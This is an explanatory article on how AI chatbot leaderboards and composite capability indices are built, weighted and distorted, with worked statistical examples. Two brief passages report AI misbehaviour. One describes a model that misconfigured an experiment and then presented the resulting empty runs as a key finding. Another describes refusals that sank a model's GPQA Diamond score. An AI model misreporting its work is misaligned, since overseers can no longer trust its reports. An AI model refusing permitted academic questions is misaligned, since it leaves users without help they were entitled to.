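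Bradley–Terry gives each model a single strength, so it has the same limitation as an item response model with one ability. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 69% of the time. But if A is strong in programming, C is strong in poetry, and most of the prompts they answer together are about poetry, C may win most of the votes between them. No set of three ratings can reproduce all three results.

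### The same abilities, a different rating

A single strength hides differences between categories. In a hypothetical pair of systems, one wins 70% of the comparisons on coding prompts and 45% of the rest. Rearranging the formula gives a rating lead of 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) for a win rate p, so that system is 147 points ahead in coding and 35 behind elsewhere.

| Coding's share of votes | Overall win rate | Overall rating lead |
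|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 45% = 50% | 0 |
| Two fifths | 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 45% = 55% | 35 points |

The system gains 35 points in the second row because visitors asked more coding questions.

Arena's mix of prompts changes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena began counting votes from a new source in May. Since March, it had been turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two random models. Prompts in these chats are longer, harder and more often about coding than those in the usual comparisons. Arena said scores might shift slightly as it added the votes.

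The new votes also had two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit so that neither counts towards a model's rating.

### How far category ranks depart from overall ranks

Arena also sorts prompts into categories automatically and publishes separate ratings for them. In 2024 it added a category for hard prompts. A language model checked each prompt against seven criteria, including specificity, domain knowledge and the need for problem-solving, and prompts that met at least six counted as hard. According to Local AI Master (2026), an independent guide to the site, about a third of prompts fall in that category and the hardest 5.5% fall in a newer one called Expert.

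A prompt can belong to several categories. In November, software and IT services accounted for 33% of all votes and creative writing for 16%. The table shows how some leading models ranked, with ratings in brackets.

| Model | Overall | Creative writing | Software and IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st (1,527) | 4th (1,518) | 1st (1,549) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2nd (1,520) | 2nd (1,521) | 2nd (1,548) |
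| Muse Wonder | 4th (1,512) | 12th (1,488) | 3rd (1,545) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th (1,507) | 3rd (1,518) | 9th (1,534) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8th (1,502) | 1st (1,525) | Below 15th |
| GPT-6 Astra | Below 15th | Below 15th | 15th (1,527) |

Each Arena category has its own scale, so only the gaps within a category are meaningful. Meta's Muse Wonder leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 10 points overall and by at least 18 in software, but trails it by 37 in creative writing. A novelist who followed the overall ranking would therefore pick the model that voters like less for fiction. The loss would be modest, since a 37-point lead means winning 55 votes in 100.

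Ranks shift further among older models. OpenAI's GPT-5 is 113th overall and 163rd in creative writing, while Claude Opus 4 with extended thinking is 128th overall and 74th in creative writing. Small differences in rating can cause large jumps in rank because many models have similar ratings. Even the overall top 15 are within 34 points of each other.

Chance alone can also change a model's place. If a model has received n votes against opponents of similar strength, the 95% confidence interval on its rating is roughly ±680/√n. In one small category of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the leader had only 179 votes, and its rating of 1,503 had an interval of ±47. Arena uses these intervals to calculate a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the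 number whose whole interval lies below its own. The leader's range was 1st to 38th.

In the November creative writing table, the average model had about 7,100 votes, for an interval of about ±8. Fable 5.2's four-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon could easily be due to chance. Its 37-point lead over Muse Wonder is probably real, because even with only 1,000 votes each, the uncertainty in the difference would be about ±30. In the overall table, the average model had about 43,000 votes, for an interval of about ±3. That interval covers only chance variation in the votes and doesn't reflect that a different mix of prompts could move a model by 35 points.

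*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found similar shifts in other categories, with sharp changes in rank for mathematics and data processing and unstable ranks on politically contested prompts. In June 2026 Arena, which runs the leaderboard, wrote that aggregated leaderboards "obscure key performance differences" in web development, and it split its leaderboard for that area into categories after analysing more than 250,000 prompts.

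### Length and formatting

Voters may also reward an answer for looking thorough. In 2024 the research organization LMSYS, which then ran the site, tried to separate this effect from the quality of the content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

Log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z terms compare the answers' length, headers, bold text and lists, and the γ values measure how much voters respond to each. For length, z is based on (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B). A 20-word difference therefore gives a z of much larger magnitude between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520.

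Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times that of lists (0.031). Once the model had accounted for style, several rankings changed:

| Model | Overall rank, before and after | Hard-prompt rank, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 mini | 6th → 18th | 5th → 13th |
| GPT-4o mini | 6th → 11th | 4th → 11th |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th → 4th | 2nd → 1st |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16th → 10th | 14th → 7th |

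ChatGPT-4o stayed first on both lists, so style didn't explain all of the rankings. Formatting affected Claude 3 Opus's rank more than length did. Controlling for length alone moved it from 16th to 14th overall, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th.

LMSYS warned that style control can't prove what caused a vote. A worked solution to a reasoning problem is longer than a bare answer and more likely to be right. If voters reward the reasoning, the statistical model may wrongly attribute their votes to length and lower the rating of a system that reasons well. If a reader wants clear formatting, the rating without style control is the relevant one. Arena publishes its text ratings with and without style control.

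### Private testing and unequal exposure

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that Arena's procedures favoured a few large companies. They analysed 2 million comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

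Choosing the best of many results raises a rating through luck alone. Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and each had about 1,200 votes, for a standard error of 10 points. The best of them would typically appear about 20 points stronger than it was. Fresh votes after the release would remove this advantage, but not the advantage a company gains by learning from private testing which version voters really prefer.

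The platform also showed some companies' models much more often than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, about ten times the highest rate for Ai2. Extra votes narrow the confidence interval around a model's rating and give the company more examples of what voters ask and prefer, though they don't raise the rating by themselves.

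To measure how much Arena data help, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of them. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of about 200 rating points against the same opponent. The experiment shows that a company could train for the leaderboard, but it did not measure how much any company did.

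The operators also removed 205 of the 243 models from the comparisons without announcing it, while their official list of removed models had 47. A removed model's rating comes from the prompts people sent while it was on the site, so it reflects a different mix of questions from its newer rivals' ratings. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every private result and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

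The operators disputed the study when it appeared, saying that they had described pre-release testing publicly since March 2024, that any company was welcome to submit more models, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use. In its *FAQ*, Arena defends the practice by arguing that companies always test many versions and that testing them on Arena lets the public influence which ones are released. A version gets a public score only if its company chooses to release it and it meets Arena's policy. Companies can therefore still drop weak versions without a public score, which was the main complaint.

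LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes a later change to the ranking code that addresses unequal exposure by reweighting the data to treat models with fewer comparisons fairly. The change doesn't affect how much data each company receives. Both sides also had something at stake. Eight of the study's 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which had submitted its own models to the leaderboard, and Arena earns its income by selling evaluations to companies, including those it ranks.

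### The Llama 4 episode

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena rating for Llama 4 Maverick. The rating belonged to an "experimental" version that Meta had customized to please voters, not the version people could download. Arena's operators said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, that Meta should have made this clearer. They added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and tightened their rules. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said in a podcast quoted by Willison that the released model ranked lower because it had no such tuning.

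In a ranking that LMArena calculated from votes cast between April and July 2025, the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick came 9th, just ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the November 2026 table, Gemini 2.5 Flash is 161st and the released version of Maverick is 260th, behind Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B. The 2025 ranking did not control for style, which probably helped the experimental version. Even so, the two versions ended up far apart largely because Meta had tuned the experimental one for voters.

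### A rating for each prompt

Category ratings are still averages, since "software" covers everything from a spreadsheet formula to a compiler. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranks chatbots separately for each prompt. The method uses a language model trained on Arena votes to predict every chatbot's Bradley–Terry strength on a given prompt. A company can combine the predictions for a set of typical prompts to rank chatbots for a particular use, such as answering tax questions.

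These ratings have to be predictions because most prompts have only one vote. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* page explains that Arena visitors almost never send the same prompt to more than one pair of models. Researchers can check the predictions against a large set of held-out votes, but they can't check the ranking for any one prompt.

Frick and colleagues also built a router that uses these predictions to choose a chatbot for each prompt. In January 2025 it reached first place on the leaderboard, even though it had to rely on predictions, unlike Fowler and colleagues' ideal selector. This suggests that no single chatbot was voters' favourite on every kind of prompt. But the router was trained on the same kind of votes that later determined its rank, so part of its success may have come from predicting which style voters would like.

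### When voters can't tell two good answers apart

A rating has no maximum, unlike a score on a test with an answer key, but voters can still create a ceiling by asking easy questions. If someone asks for the capital of France and both models answer correctly, the vote will be a tie or depend on style. Such votes pull the two models' ratings together, even if the models differ widely on harder questions.

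Suppose a system wins 70% of votes on prompts where the difference shows, and 50% on all other prompts.

| Share of votes where the difference shows | Overall win rate | Overall rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70.0% | 147 points |
| 33%, the share of hard prompts | 56.6% | 46 points |
| 5.5%, the share of Expert prompts | 51.1% | 8 points |

If two systems differ only on Expert prompts, and those prompts account for 1,100 of the 20,000 votes between them, the overall lead would be 8 points, with an uncertainty of about ±5. The lead in the Expert category would be 147 points, with an uncertainty of about ±22. Filtering out easy prompts is worth the lost votes when those prompts don't help distinguish the systems. If the systems differed on easy prompts too, filtering would mostly make the result noisier.

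Harder prompts don't always spread the leaders out. In November, the top 15 models were within 22 points of each other in software, compared with 43 in creative writing. Results on FrontierCode suggest that the leaders are less equal at programming than these ratings imply. GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder on version 2.0, yet Arena's voters put Argon 21 points and Muse Wonder 18 points ahead of Astra in software. The tasks differ a lot, since Arena users usually send short requests. In the first nine months of Arena's data, conversations averaged 1.3 exchanges. Voters may also judge code by how it reads and miss faults that would show up only when someone ran or maintained it.

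*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions, rather than performance on long and consequential tasks. Chiang and colleagues found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters, but they checked this in early 2024, when models were weaker and made more mistakes that an ordinary visitor could spot.

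*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people's standards have risen as models have improved. If so, voters might notice smaller faults and keep the ratings apart for longer, but they would still have to recognize the mistakes. Arena's hard and Expert categories select prompts by difficulty but don't test the voters. Some people who ask an expert question know the field well enough to catch a subtle error, while others ask because they don't know the answer.

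## How composite indices are built and what they drop

The maker of a composite index chooses which tests to include and how to combine them, whereas Arena's visitors decide which prompts count towards a rating. Artificial Analysis sets the weight of each test in its Intelligence Index by hand. Epoch AI instead fits a statistical model that estimates a single ability score for each system.

### Nine tests and their weights

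Version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories. Artificial Analysis lists these tests:

| Category | Test | Tasks | What the score measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (office projects with messy files) | 91 | Elo rating from comparisons between models | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 657 | Objectives completed, with no credit after a guardrail violation | 5% |
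| | GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 100 | Answers that meet every criterion | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | Tests and criteria, with zero for failing a blocker | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Pass rate | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | Pass rate | 15% |
| | CritPt, hard subset (research physics) | 40 | Correct answers | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (open-answer questions) | 3,000 | Accuracy (10%) and avoiding hallucination (5%) | 15% |
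| | HLE-Diamond (from Humanity's Last Exam) | 1,000 | Correct answers | 10% |

Some categories overlap in ways their names don't show. Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science are in different categories, but both use automatic tests to grade command-line work, so a quarter of the index depends on that kind of work.

Individual tasks also have very unequal weights. One CritPt problem is worth 0.25 index points, as much as 25 questions from HLE-Diamond or 50 from AA-Omniscience. Because some tests have few tasks, the index is noisier than its thousands of questions would lead a reader to expect. For a system that solves about half the tasks, the choice of tasks in the two coding and two science tests alone gives the index a standard error of about 1.5 points. Some of this error cancels when two systems face the same tasks, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one system is better.

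### Mixing ratings, accuracy and hallucination

Averaging requires scores on a common scale, but an Elo rating has no maximum, so the index's designers have to decide how many rating points make up the full scale from 0 to 100. If they choose 1,000, a 100-point lead on AA-Briefcase, which has a weight of 15%, adds 1.5 points to the index. If they choose 2,000, the same lead adds 0.75. The choice of scale therefore works like a second weight that the table of percentages doesn't show.

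Because a rating is relative, it also doesn't show how good the work is. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5 met more of AA-Briefcase's criteria than any other model, but met all of a task's criteria on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%. A model can have the top rating on such a test and still produce work that needs correcting nearly every time.

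AA-Omniscience adds a different judgement, about how heavily to penalise wrong answers. Suppose one system answers every question and gets 60% right, while another gets 50% right, gets 10% wrong and declines the rest. If we treat the hallucination rate as the share of all questions answered wrongly, the first system earns 6 points for accuracy and 3 for avoiding hallucination, or 9 in total. The second earns 5 and 4.5, so it scores half a point higher despite answering fewer questions correctly. That rule is sensible for a medical assistant, but less obviously right for a brainstorming tool, where a person will discard the bad suggestions anyway.

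### Changing a weight or a test

Equal category weights leave plenty of room for different profiles to tie. Take two invented systems:

| | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | 25% each | Science 20%, coding 30% | Science 30%, coding 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven system | 70 | 70 | 30 | 70 | **60** | **62** | **58** |
| Even system | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | **60** | **60** | **60** |

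The uneven system ranks ahead if the weight on science drops five points to 20%, and behind if it rises five points to 30%. Both weights are reasonable.

Replacing a test can also break the tie. If a harder science test halves both systems' science scores, the uneven system's average falls to 56.25 and the even system's to 52.5. The uneven system now leads by almost four points because its science score was lower to begin with, so halving it removed fewer points.

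Real indices often replace their tests. Artificial Analysis now lists 14 older tests as legacy, including MMLU-Pro, AIME (a mathematics contest) and GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions). It has replaced earlier versions of FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench, CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam with harder ones. None of the nine current tests is devoted to mathematics, so a system that is strongest in mathematics has fewer chances to show it.

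Such a revision may already have erased Claude Fable 5.1's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (Le Recul, 2026), a comparison on a French technology site, reports that the scores of 66 and 61 came from an outdated version of the index, and that both models scored 53 on the version current in early September. Both results are correct for their own set of tests, but readers cannot tell which set a quoted score comes from unless the article gives the version number.

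Updating an index is still better than keeping saturated tests in it, but good replacements are hard to find. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

### One ability for each system

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids hand-set weights. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method, which resembles the two-parameter item response model but treats a whole benchmark as if it were one item:

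Expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, the counterpart of an item's discrimination. Fitting finds the values that together best reproduce all the known scores.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index's scale. A system at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI, while a system at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Because ARC-AGI scores rise more steeply, the test better distinguishes systems near its difficulty level, but it also goes from too hard to too easy over a narrower range.

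The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other system relative to those two.

The main advantage of Epoch AI's index is that it can compare systems that haven't taken the same tests. If one system took an easy exam and another a hard one, the systems that took both make the two results comparable. The index can therefore track progress over years even as individual benchmarks come and go. The original fit used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Epoch has since increased the number of benchmarks to 41, according to its *Overview*.

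The method also reduces the influence of saturated tests without anyone having to retire them, because a benchmark that a system nearly aces contributes little to the estimate.

But like any model with a single ability, it can't represent an uneven profile. If four benchmarks had the same difficulty and slope, the original method would give the invented uneven and even systems the same capability, because 60% is the best single prediction for both. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a system's capabilities and give examples where their prediction fails. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models showed the reverse.

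Two systems with similar index scores can therefore perform very differently on a single benchmark. Epoch AI's results page *GPT-5.2* gives that model an index score of 155, three points above Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 solved 48% of a set of chess puzzles, while Opus 4.5 solved 14%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 scored 32% and Opus 4.5 scored 5%. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized system may get a low index score despite being very capable in its own domain.

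### What happens when one benchmark becomes two

The list of benchmarks affects the weights in Epoch's index, even though nobody chooses those weights. Ho and colleagues admit that splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty in effect doubles its weight in the fit, although the questions and the systems' answers stay the same.

How much this matters depends on how many scores a system has, which averaged about seven in the original data. Suppose a system has eight scores, on benchmarks with the same difficulty and a slope of 0.1. It scores 65% on seven and 80% on the eighth. With difficulties and slopes held fixed, the best single prediction under the original fitting method is the average, 66.9%, which puts the system 7.0 points above the benchmarks' difficulty. If the eighth benchmark is split into two and the system scores 80% on both, the average rises to 68.3% and the system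 moves to 7.7 points above that difficulty.

That 0.7-point gain is a third of GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1. For a system with scores on all 41 benchmarks, the same split would add only about 0.15 points, so the flaw mostly affects systems with few results.

A pool with three similar mathematics tests and one law test gives mathematics more influence, even if its creators didn't intend that. Ho and colleagues would prefer to fit their statistical model to results on individual questions, but most benchmarks don't have these publicly available. Artificial Analysis's fixed category weights protect against this overweighting, since adding a coding test leaves coding at 25% of the index.

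To recover some of the detail that a single index drops, Epoch AI also calculates a separate score for each domain. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each system's capability using only its results in one domain, such as software engineering. Astra's record of 170 in mathematics comes from this method. The scores show which systems are unusually strong in a domain at a given time. They can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in programming, because Epoch scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

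### A tie on the index and a gap at work

Epoch also tested whether its index matches performance on its own staff's jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that Epoch's employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Each task has a rubric listing what a human employee's work would have to get right, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

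In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% across five categories of task. A month later, Hong tested six models, including their successors. GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index. No model met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

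The type of task may explain part of the 17-point gap. The models in the October test did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that takes judgement. Most benchmark tasks are easy to grade, so an index built from benchmarks is likely to miss differences in judgement. Hong found that models in the research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

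The 17 points are a difference between two averages. With five equally weighted categories, the gap could come from 17 points in each or 85 points in one. The tasks and standards also come from a single research organisation, so a law firm or a hospital might well get a different ranking.

Rubric percentages are hard to interpret too. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A study with an error like that can be worthless and still fail only a few rubric items. Hong and colleagues therefore warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to automating the job.

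The result that no model met the standard also depends on which tasks Epoch kept. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. As long as Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered, results on the remaining tasks will understate how much of the work models can do.

### A composite that comes with its profile

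*A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, combines scores in a way that makes weak areas easy to see. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching the range and level of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities, and divides those abilities into ten equally weighted domains. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 57%.

The paper publishes the domain scores alongside the totals. GPT-5 earned all 10 points in mathematics and all 10 in reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. It earned 37 of a possible 70 points in the other seven domains. Without the domain scores, a reader might take the 57% total to mean that GPT-5 is a little over halfway to human ability in everything.

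Each domain's 10-point limit also stops extraordinary mathematical ability from making up for poor memory. But, like the cap on the jaggedness index, it excludes any ability beyond the human standard from the total.

The equal weights are open to the same objection as any others, since a person who can't form new memories is usually much more impaired than one who is slow at arithmetic. A commenter on Hong and colleagues' article reported that a rule penalizing uneven profiles cuts GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would cut it to zero because GPT-5 scores zero in one domain. Any of these totals could be reasonable for some purpose, but readers need the ten domain scores to recalculate the total for another.

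The same reader noted that GPT-5 fully automated only 1.7% of 240 real freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index. Such projects need several abilities at once, so one missing ability can ruin a job even if the others are excellent. This is a reason to give more attention to the lowest scores, though it doesn't show that GPT-5 failed those jobs because it lacked memory.

### Biology and hacking are mostly missing

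None of these composites tests for dangerous capabilities. Artificial Analysis does not describe any of its nine tests as measuring whether a system could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The ten domains in *A Definition of AGI* cover general mental abilities. Epoch's general pool contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks.

Epoch AI therefore built a separate index for hacking. It first combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to examine Anthropic's statements about Claude Mythos Preview. The current index, Cyber ECI, adds 34 such benchmarks to the older version of the general fit. Some systems, including an early version of Mythos Preview, have a cyber score but no general one, so they don't appear in the general ranking. Epoch's other two domain scores cover mathematics and software engineering, so biology has none.

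A newer composite, GDPx, does include both subjects. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, chose 11 domains where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, among them biology, cybersecurity and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly in software engineering. But GDPx has only 206 tasks, about 19 per domain, and they measure professional work. Skill in a biologist's ordinary work may overlap with what a weapons maker needs, but the score wouldn't show whether a system could help with the dangerous steps.

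An index without a misuse test gives zero weight to a system's ability to help an attacker. Whether a new system's score rises or stays the same, the score doesn't directly measure whether that ability has improved. Someone could still try to infer this from general ability, but that would be a prediction about an untested skill.

Adding a misuse test to an index would help less than it seems. Suppose the test had a weight of 5%, and a system's score on it rose from 20% to 80%. The index would rise by 3 points, the same as if the system had gained 20 points on a coding test with a weight of 15%. Readers could not tell from the total which had happened, and a ranking that rewards high scores would treat both as improvements.

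Composites can also hide the effects of safeguards meant to prevent misuse. Vals AI tested Claude Fable 5 with a setting that sent refused questions to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that counting those refusals as failures barely changed the overall Vals Index, which went from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, however, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from 2nd place to 94th. A biology student using Fable 5 without the fallback would notice the difference.

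## Whether one general factor makes the unevenness unimportant

An index with no hacking test could still predict hacking skill well if systems that improve at one thing improve at everything. Scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, which is the best argument for judging AI systems by a single number.

### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the same models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A mathematics test and a coding test therefore typically rank models almost as similarly as two mathematics tests do.

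A single score also predicts other results well. Ho and colleagues used theirs to predict each model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long people need for it) that the model can complete at a given success rate. The score explained 85% of the variation in time horizon on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested how well a model's scores on some benchmarks predict its score on another. Zhu took 96 configurations (a configuration is a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on twelve benchmarks from Artificial Analysis' July 2026 leaderboard, then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional and agent work, the plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and using three separate factors instead of the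 average raised this to 81%. That gain is probably real but small, and it reversed under tree-based prediction methods, which fitted the data worse. A buyer who knows a model's average already has most of the information its other scores could give about a new test.

### The general factor in people and in models

People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a single general ability to explain this. Statisticians use the term "general factor" more cautiously, to mean one dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests.

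Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in 591 models' results on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. One factor explained 66% of the variation in scores, while in humans it usually explains 40% to 50%. However, nine of the 12 tests were parts of MMLU, whose subjects correlate closely, and none tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or mostly acquired knowledge.

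Later studies found factors at least as strong. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. The paper treats this as a weakness of the benchmarks, which may be too similar to show any differences that exist.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it works much like an average. The other half was spread over a second component, which was only borderline distinguishable from chance, and many small ones that looked like noise.

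The second component contrasts office and computer tasks with video, visual prediction and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore named it "Claudiness" and suggested that Anthropic had produced this pattern on purpose by focusing on agents and coding. The general factor explains half of the variation in scores, a smaller share than the other studies found, possibly because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied. Even that share may be too high, because Epoch estimated missing scores from similar results, which tends to strengthen existing patterns.

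### High correlations alongside low scores

A strong general factor means that models rank in roughly the same order on different tests. Each model can still be better at some things than others. In this invented example, four weak models and four leading models take the same two exams.

| Model | Law | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 30% | 14% | 22% |
| 3 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
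| 4 | 50% | 24% | 37% |
| 5 | 86% | 44% | 65% |
| 6 | 88% | 40% | 64% |
| 7 | 90% | 42% | 66% |
| 8 | 92% | 38% | 65% |

The correlation between the two exams is 0.98, yet the leaders average 89% in law and 41% in chemistry. Correlation doesn't depend on average scores, so subtracting 30 points from every chemistry score would leave it unchanged. The gap is smaller in Ilić and Gignac's data, where scores on Winogrande, a test of reading comprehension, correlated at 0.91 with scores on law and ethics questions, although the averages were 74% and 51%. Guessing explains some of that gap, since it earns 50% on Winogrande's two-option questions and 25% on the others.

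Among models 5 to 8 alone, the correlation is −0.80. The model that does best in law does worst in chemistry, and the four models' averages are within two points of each other. As with MMLU's science and non-science scores, the high correlation across the whole group comes mostly from the gap between weak and strong models.

If a model's score in each domain is its general ability plus a separate strength or weakness in that domain, the expected correlation between two domains is

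r = G²/(G² + S²)

where G is the standard deviation of general ability among the models compared and S is that of the domain-specific part. With G at 20 points and S at 5, r is 400/425, or 0.94. Among leaders whose general ability varies by only 3 points, it is 9/34, or 0.26. The models are exactly as uneven in both cases.

### What happens in narrower groups

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) analyzed a public leaderboard of open-weight models. Across 4,576 models, scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, had a correlation of about 0.5 with scores on MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. Among 188 better-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes, but the correlation among the 188 stayed negative after they controlled for size, so how those models were selected probably matters too.

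They also prove that, whatever positive weights an index of two tests uses, its correlation with at least one of them can be no higher than √((1 + r)/2), where r is the correlation between the tests. At Epoch's cross-category median of r = 0.68, the limit is about 0.92, so an index can track both tests closely. At r = −0.64, the limit is about 0.42. On the full leaderboard, the model with the best average ranked 441st in MATH.

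Sha and Zhao then sorted the models by average score and estimated how many separate dimensions the six benchmarks measured in each group of 500. The estimate fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The strongest models thus had more varied profiles than those just behind them. Buyers usually draw their shortlists from the strongest models, where an average score hides more of the differences between models than it does just below the top.

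A wide range of release dates has the same effect as a mix of weak and strong models. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Its data on time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and nearly any test would rank the newer model higher. Three studies removed the effect of release date or model size and measured what was left. Two of them are Krakauer (2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which used 19 models and five benchmarks, and Kearns (2026), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which used 19 reasoning tasks from the collection BIG-Bench Hard.

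| Study | Measure of agreement | What the researcher removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | First component's share of variance | Release date | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | First factor's share of common variance | Release date | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Average correlation between tasks | Model size | 0.64 | 0.48 |

A general factor survived in all three. Zhu's drop of 14.9 points is very uncertain, with an interval from a small rise to a fall of 33 points. Zhu also notes that the adjustment removes real progress, since later models are better partly because their makers learned how to build them. The adjusted figures are better suited to choosing among models from the same few months, and the unadjusted ones to tracking AI over years.

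### Near-copies

Many leaderboards are full of near-copies of the same models, which can raise or lower the correlation between scores in different subjects. Suppose that 100 entries all derive from two base models. If one base model is better at both law and chemistry, the correlation across the 100 entries will be close to 1, but if each is better at one subject, it will be close to −1. Newer base models usually beat older ones at most things, so near-copies will more often inflate the correlation.

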